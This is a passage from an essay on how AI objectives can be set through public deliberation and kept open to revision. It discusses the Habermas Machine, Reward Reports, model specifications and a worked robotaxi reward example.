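3. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the group the leading statements.
4. People rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements in light of the criticisms, and people rank those too.

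The second model is a reward model and the voting rule comes from social choice theory, so this deliberation tool uses both of the methods that deliberation was supposed to correct. The designers chose a rule whose results aren't distorted when very similar statements split the vote, which deals with one of the problems in the last section.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. The machine also left groups less divided. The gap between the share of a group that agreed with a proposal and the share that disagreed grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

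People in another set of groups rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their disagreements didn't shrink. This counts against the view that hearing other people's reasons is enough to reduce disagreement. But they couldn't answer one another, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly skipped the stage in which experts give evidence, so participants didn't learn from specialists as they would in a deliberative poll.

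The process produces a paragraph that most of the group endorses, which must still be turned into an objective. Ana, Ben and Cleo might all endorse the statement "Speeds on our street should protect children while keeping journeys practical", but an engineer still wouldn't know whether to set the limit at 20 or 40. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) themselves warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. Similarly, Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that AI models' moderate answers can hide clusters of people with incompatible values.

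Some critics object to seeking endorsement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, in which people shouldn't steer a discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. That is a reasonable defence of the statement as a summary, but a clear record of the disagreement may be more useful for an objective than a paragraph everyone can accept, because the engineer can at least see from it that a decision is still missing.

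### Who gets heard

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that well-resourced groups can dominate citizens' assemblies as well as less formal consultations. Organisers can respond by choosing participants at random, using moderators and letting people write in private. Writing in private also relieves participants of the pressure to say what their neighbours want to hear.

These remedies can also misrepresent or exclude people. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, so the second model in the Habermas Machine could misrepresent the people who struggle to be heard in a meeting. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. A company that screened out people who had never heard of self-driving cars would exclude some of the pedestrians who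 will have to share the streets with them.

Even with everyone present, someone has to decide how much influence a minority should have. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, apparently because they had criticised the first. Some people would call the increase fair attention to dissent, and others a reward for complaining. The designers can change the weight by choosing a different voting rule, so they need a reason for their choice.

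When people write privately and never meet, they also have little chance to build trust, which neighbours may need to keep to an agreement about their street. But AI mediation doesn't have to separate people. In an experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a buyer and a seller argue directly while one language model decides when to step in and another writes what to say.

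### When talking makes a group worse

Groups sometimes become more extreme as they talk. Residents who all start by wanting slower traffic may end up wanting to close the road. List points out that researchers have seen this *group polarisation* mostly in groups whose members already think alike, while a deliberative poll brings together a random mixture of people.

This answer works for a national poll but less well for a street, where the people who turn up may well have similar views because they are neighbours. If the organisers also invite commuters who drive through, the group will be more mixed, but they first have to decide that commuters should have a say.

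Discussion can also make a group less accurate on a question of fact. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about which of two junctions is more dangerous. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a discussion raises each person's chance to 70% but everyone follows the same speaker, the group will be right only 70% of the time. Real discussions are rarely this bad, but List notes the same trade-off between more reliable opinions and less independent ones.

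For questions that have a correct answer, a developer may do better to collect people's judgements separately, or to check the crash records. The case for deliberation is stronger when people are working out what they want, because there is then no correct answer to reach by combining separate judgements so that their independent errors cancel out.

### Twenty years for a kidney rule

In the early 2000s, Americans became concerned about how the country allocated donated kidneys. The existing system took account of patients' time on the waiting list and the extra years of life they could expect. Critics said it might be unfair to older people and that it ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. Many rounds of public consultation led to an algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

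Tessler and colleagues tell this story because the process took 20 years, but it also shows that public deliberation can produce a formula a computer can apply. People argued about what the formula should count and how much, and the system now uses it to rank patients. People can therefore negotiate a numerical objective if they have enough time.

A company that updates its cars every month can't wait 20 years. The Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes per question, but so far it has worked with groups of no more than five. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground within each table, then within each set of ten tables, and finally among the ten sets.

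Deliberating in stages can distort the result. Suppose 1,000 people are divided into ten clusters of ten tables, with ten people at each table. If each stage followed the majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people in total. Random seating would make this very unlikely, and the system is designed to pass minority views on to the next stage. Still, Tessler and colleagues say the method needs testing before anyone relies on it.

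Faster mediators don't give people more time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. There is already some evidence against assuming that people would have reached the same decisions themselves. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents converged more than the human groups they were imitating. The task was a logic puzzle with a correct answer. False agreement would be harder to spot on a question about a neighbourhood, and it would matter more because it would hide the people who still object.

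A city can save more time by holding assemblies only on large questions, such as who has priority at crossings, and letting engineers work out the details by ordinary testing.

### When people still disagree

Gilbert's first claim was that consensus on a domain's norms comes from deliberation. The evidence so far doesn't support this if consensus means agreement on what to do. Deliberative polls made people's first choices more varied on most issues. Most groups using the Habermas Machine didn't reach unanimity, and it didn't shift opinion on Brexit. List concludes that groups can't rely on discussion to produce consensus, and that the realistic model is to talk and then vote.

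Deliberation therefore needs the methods of the last section. After the discussion, Ana still wants 20, Ben 30 and Cleo 40, and they get an answer only because they accept majority voting. They also need a question with a few clear options that can be ordered along one line. List considers the objection that many issues have several dimensions, and replies that weaker kinds of structure can also prevent cycles. A taxi fleet that affects noise, bus routes, jobs and wheelchair access is a fair test of that reply, and discussion might well make people notice more dimensions.

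People who lose the vote may still accept the result if they had a real chance to change it. Their acceptance is valuable when they can't opt out of the system. But the experiments above mostly measured people's opinions at the end of the process, so they don't show whether residents would still accept the rule after a year of cars following it past their houses.

### A fair process and a bad rule

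Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, raise the more basic objection that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, and they argue that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory ones. They doubt that negotiation among all stakeholders, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, would fix this, because people with bad values may end up endorsing those values when they negotiate.

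Suppose an assembly of residents decides that robotaxis shouldn't stop near a homeless shelter. Everyone in the room had time to speak, the moderators were neutral and the vote was fair, but the rule is still unjust. A defender of deliberation can reply that the process was unfair because it left out people from the shelter, who might have changed the outcome. That reply is good in many cases, but it doesn't cover one where people from the shelter attend, explain what the rule would do to them, and are outvoted.

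Kazeev and Phan want developers to set minimum standards that no public process can lower. An AI system should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and within the law. Developers could check each standard against something other than popularity, for example by comparing a system's forecasts with what happened.

A floor like this would stop a town from voting for a chatbot that lies about vaccines. It would help less with choosing a speed limit, because all three of the neighbours' limits could be lawful and could be carried out safely and competently. Kazeev and Phan accept that many such trade-offs have no single right answer. They think methods that respect a variety of values suit these questions well, so they leave room here for the processes they criticise.

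The rule about the shelter could pass as well. A taxi can avoid a street accurately, honestly and competently, so the only part of the floor that might forbid the rule is the law. If the city's licence already requires companies to serve every neighbourhood, the assembly can't override it. But that protection would then come from an earlier political process, which could also have gone wrong.

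## How can an objective stay open to revision after deployment?

If the residents' assembly stops taxis from serving the shelter, the people harmed need a way to get the rule changed. The taxis need an objective while people argue, and they will keep maximising whatever reward their engineers last gave them. Gilbert and others have therefore proposed ways to treat the current objective as provisional. People outside the company would need to know what the objective is and have some way to change it. Gilbert's analysis starts with the power a company has when outsiders lack that knowledge and influence.

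### Power over the reward and the sensors

Engineers often add rewards to help a system learn faster, a technique called *reward shaping*. For example, a taxi might gain a point for each block it gets closer to its destination and lose one for each block it moves away. Over a complete trip, these points add up to the same total on every route, so they don't change which route is best.

Gilbert accepts that reward shaping isn't meant to change the best behaviour, but objects that it assumes somebody has already defined that behaviour. People treat bad driving in several ways. Potholes are a nuisance that the city manages, road rage is rude but tolerated, and manslaughter is a crime. A company that gives each of these a number has ranked them by its own priorities, perhaps with no legal standard to guide it. Gilbert compares this to monopoly power, because the firm alone defines good driving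 within its service area. That may be acceptable in one neighbourhood with well-understood traffic, but across a whole city the firm is deciding which harms the public will bear.

Strictly speaking, this power comes from choosing the reward, and shaping adds little to it. Gilbert's example of a public harm is the potholes that a fleet would cause on the roads it finds safest or most efficient. Heavy lorries do most of the damage to roads, so congestion may be a better example. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) mentions Los Gatos in California, where routing apps sent so many drivers along a short cut that they clogged suburban roads. Minimising each driver's travel time does not account for the delay to residents.

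*Information shaping* controls when the agent can observe the reward, and Gilbert argues that it also narrows what the agent senses. As a result, the car at the four-way stop detects only distances. Gilbert expects cities to redesign signs and junctions around what the sensors can read as such cars spread. Gilbert calls this *monopsony* power, the power of a single buyer, because regulators, manufacturers and city departments would all work to one firm's specification. The comparison is loose, since a buyer pays its suppliers, while the city might have to pay for the new signs.

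### Carriers, firewalls and open interfaces

Gilbert takes remedies for both kinds of power from competition law. A *common carrier*, such as a railway, must serve everyone on fair and equal terms. Gilbert would apply this duty to a fleet once its service area passes a certain size. A public commission would set limits on side effects such as congestion. If the fleet exceeded these limits, the company would be directly liable for damage to roads and harm to everyone using them, including people who never ride in its cars.

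For information shaping, Gilbert proposes *structuralist regulation*, which separates activities that a firm could otherwise combine to its advantage. A firewall or public interface between the organisations that produce the specification would stop the taxi operator from deciding alone which road users its cars must notice. Outside auditors could inspect the sensor inputs and check, for instance, that the cars respond to a cyclist's hand signal.

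Gilbert also suggests open application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one organisation's software exchange data with another's. If one fleet dominates a city, an open API would let smaller services connect to the same road systems and let the city see traffic data. Companies could bid for access to a neighbourhood or apply for a licence, on terms the city could revise as traffic changed. Auctions alone might leave poor neighbourhoods without bidders, so the common-carrier duty would still matter.

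These remedies serve two aims. *Integrity* means that an AI company must protect the norms that law or custom has already settled, such as stopping at a stop sign. *Interoperability* applies where norms are still unsettled. It means that outsiders must be able to understand and evaluate the system's interfaces, so that people can settle those norms later. For example, people may still need to decide whether pedestrians may walk out in front of cars that always stop, so a company should not build in an answer that would be hard to undo.

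This division is sensible, but somebody has to decide which norms are settled. Integrity also protects bad customs, so people need a way to reopen settled norms. Vehicle recalls don't provide one, because regulators use them to enforce existing standards.

### What a Reward Report records

Gilbert and several colleagues proposed *Reward Reports* to keep a system's objective open to revision. A Reward Report is a public document that explains what a system is optimising and why, and its authors update it for as long as the system runs.

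The proposal distinguishes three kinds of feedback. In *control* feedback, a car brakes because a pedestrian has stepped out. In *behaviour* feedback, engineers retrain the car because it brakes too hard. In *exogenous* feedback, the surroundings change in response to the system, as when pedestrians stop looking before they cross. Designers can rarely predict exogenous feedback well enough to include it in the reward, so Gilbert and colleagues want people to watch for it and record it.

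A report has six sections. The entries on the right are invented, for a taxi fleet:

| Section | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward applies | In force from 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what else the designers monitor, and known failures | The reward counts trip time; staff also monitor bus ridership |
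| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest decisions | Residents can object to the transport commission |
| Implementation | How engineers built and weighted the reward, and how they measure its parts | 3 points off for hitting debris, set after trial drives |
| Evaluation | Tests, their limits, and the standards the system must meet | Road tests against the commission's limits |
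| System maintenance | When to review, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Review yearly, or when bus ridership falls by 15% |

The early trigger matters because some effects are hard to reverse. Suppose a bus route loses 4% of its remaining passengers each month to the taxis, and the operator will close it once ridership falls below 70% of the original level. That happens in the ninth month, so a yearly review would come too late. Ridership is down 15% after four months, so a trigger at that level would give the company and the city five months to act. But they can set this trigger only if somebody has thought of buses beforehand. For effects that nobody foresaw, the proposal also allows a group to have the power to trigger an audit, which gives dissenters a formal route into the process.

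The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag replies that were biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report on BlenderBot 3 with help from Meta's designers. Its questions include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. An ordinary description of the model's accuracy and training data would not cover these questions.

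The other examples in the paper cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The researchers also invited volunteers to write reports on popular systems. These efforts show that people can fill in the template, but they are weak evidence that companies will adopt it, because a company would have to keep its own report up to date even when the answers are embarrassing. A report also doesn't force anyone to act. A company could record that residents object to its reward and leave the reward unchanged.

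### Rulebooks for chatbots

AI companies have begun to publish a related kind of document, the model specification, which describes how they intend their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) survey this practice around the world in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* and add that little independent guidance exists for writing these specifications. Nathan Lambert also worked on Reward Reports.

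OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of its Model Spec so that people could discuss the practical choices behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company revises it. Any employee can propose a change, and outsiders can send comments. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, including exercises like the public-input trial in the last section, but the company still decides, with a broad group of staff from different departments approving the final version.

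In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the resulting constraints.

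A default is the easiest kind of objective to revise, because a user can change it by asking and nobody has to retrain the model. But only the people giving instructions can do this. Other people affected by the result cannot, such as the subject of a chatbot's answer or the resident of a street that a passenger wants to use as a short cut.

Publishing each version of an objective lets outsiders check what has changed and criticize the details, which they couldn't do if a company kept its reward function secret. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous one and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

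Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. On the *Claude’s Constitution* page, the company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed, as did several Claude models. Anthropic makes the final decisions about the intentions in the document because they are its own.

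Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. This makes the constitution harder for the public to challenge in detail, although it is in the public domain, so anyone can publish an amended version. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

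Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic promises to be open about where its models depart from its document, for example in the reports it publishes with them. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text and partly because it can't cover every situation. OpenAI has released a set of tests for comparing models with the Spec. It leaves the details of training out of the Spec because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. That is reasonable in a statement of aims, but a Reward Report would include the rewards and how engineers weighted them, so outsiders could look for the cause of a failure as well as notice it.

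European regulators will see somewhat more. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code must describe a model's intended principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The report argues that this information is meant to help the EU's AI Office judge whether a company is handling large-scale risks properly. This is a form of outside audit, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should be franker or more tactful.

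### From a commission's decision to a car's reward

A body outside the company must be able to require changes to a fleet that drives on public roads. Gilbert returns to the car that drives over broken glass and suggests that it could be "street legal" if its collisions with debris are rare enough or do little enough damage, with a third party setting the thresholds.

In the earlier version of this example, the car lost 1 point for each minute and 3 for each piece of debris, so it took a 14-minute detour to avoid a littered 10-minute route. Residents of the littered streets complain to the city's transport commission that taxis avoid their streets. After public hearings, the commission decides that taxis may not avoid a street because of litter, and sets a limit on damage to the road. The company's engineers then cut the debris penalty to 1.5. In their tests, on a street with two pieces of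 debris, the car now takes the direct route.

An independent auditor then checks the trip records and finds that taxis still avoid the dirtiest streets, which have four pieces of debris. The engineers add a penalty of 5 for avoiding a littered street:

| Reward | Two pieces: direct | Two pieces: detour | Four pieces: direct | Four pieces: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −16 | **−14** | −22 | **−14** |
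| First revision | **−13** | −14 | −16 | **−14** |
| Second revision | **−13** | −19 | **−16** | −19 |

Bold marks the route the car chooses. If the auditor had only confirmed that the company had lowered the penalty, the first revision would have passed. The commission decided what the taxis should do and left these numbers to the engineers. Its limit on road damage also guards against the obvious side effect, that the cars now hit more debris. The log of changes would record the complaint, the decision, both revisions and the audit, so a later commission could see why the penalty of 5 is there and remove it if the city starts cleaning the streets.

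### When revision is slow or comes too late

Even this small change might require retraining and retesting the cars twice, since a new penalty can alter their behaviour in places nobody had considered. Keeping separate scores for time, debris and service, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend, would make the weights easier to change. Separate scores wouldn't help if the commission wanted the cars to respond to shouting but they had no microphones. A firm's choice of sensors can therefore be harder to reverse than its choice of reward, so a regulator with limited time should probably examine the sensors first.

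Frequent changes also make cars harder to predict. OpenAI wants its Spec to be revisable without becoming "an unstable moving target", and this concern is more serious on a road. In the earlier game between a driver and a pedestrian, crossing was the pedestrian's better choice only if the car was more than 95% likely to stop. Suppose a city gives pedestrians priority, and 90% of the fleet receives new software that stops 99% of the time, while the other 10% runs the old version, which stops half the time. A pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart faces a 94.1% chance that the next one will stop, and so should still wait. The company would do better to test the change thoroughly and then switch every car at once, with public notice, as Sweden did when it moved traffic to the other side of the road.

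The commission could also fall under the influence of the company it regulates. It would depend on the company for trip data and for engineers who understand the reward, and the company would have more reason than any resident to attend every hearing. The city can reduce this dependence by hiring its own auditors and collecting some of its own traffic data. Other interests, such as a rival taxi firm, might demand audits to cause delay, so the commission would need the power to reject frivolous requests.

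The commission's authority also depends on what it can do if the company refuses to comply. In Gilbert's example of the suburb, a taxi company offers to take over the bus routes. Once the city has sold its buses, suspending the taxis would leave commuters with no way to get to work, and both sides would know it. The city therefore has a reason to keep enough of its own service to manage without the taxis for a few months, even if handing over the routes would be cheaper.
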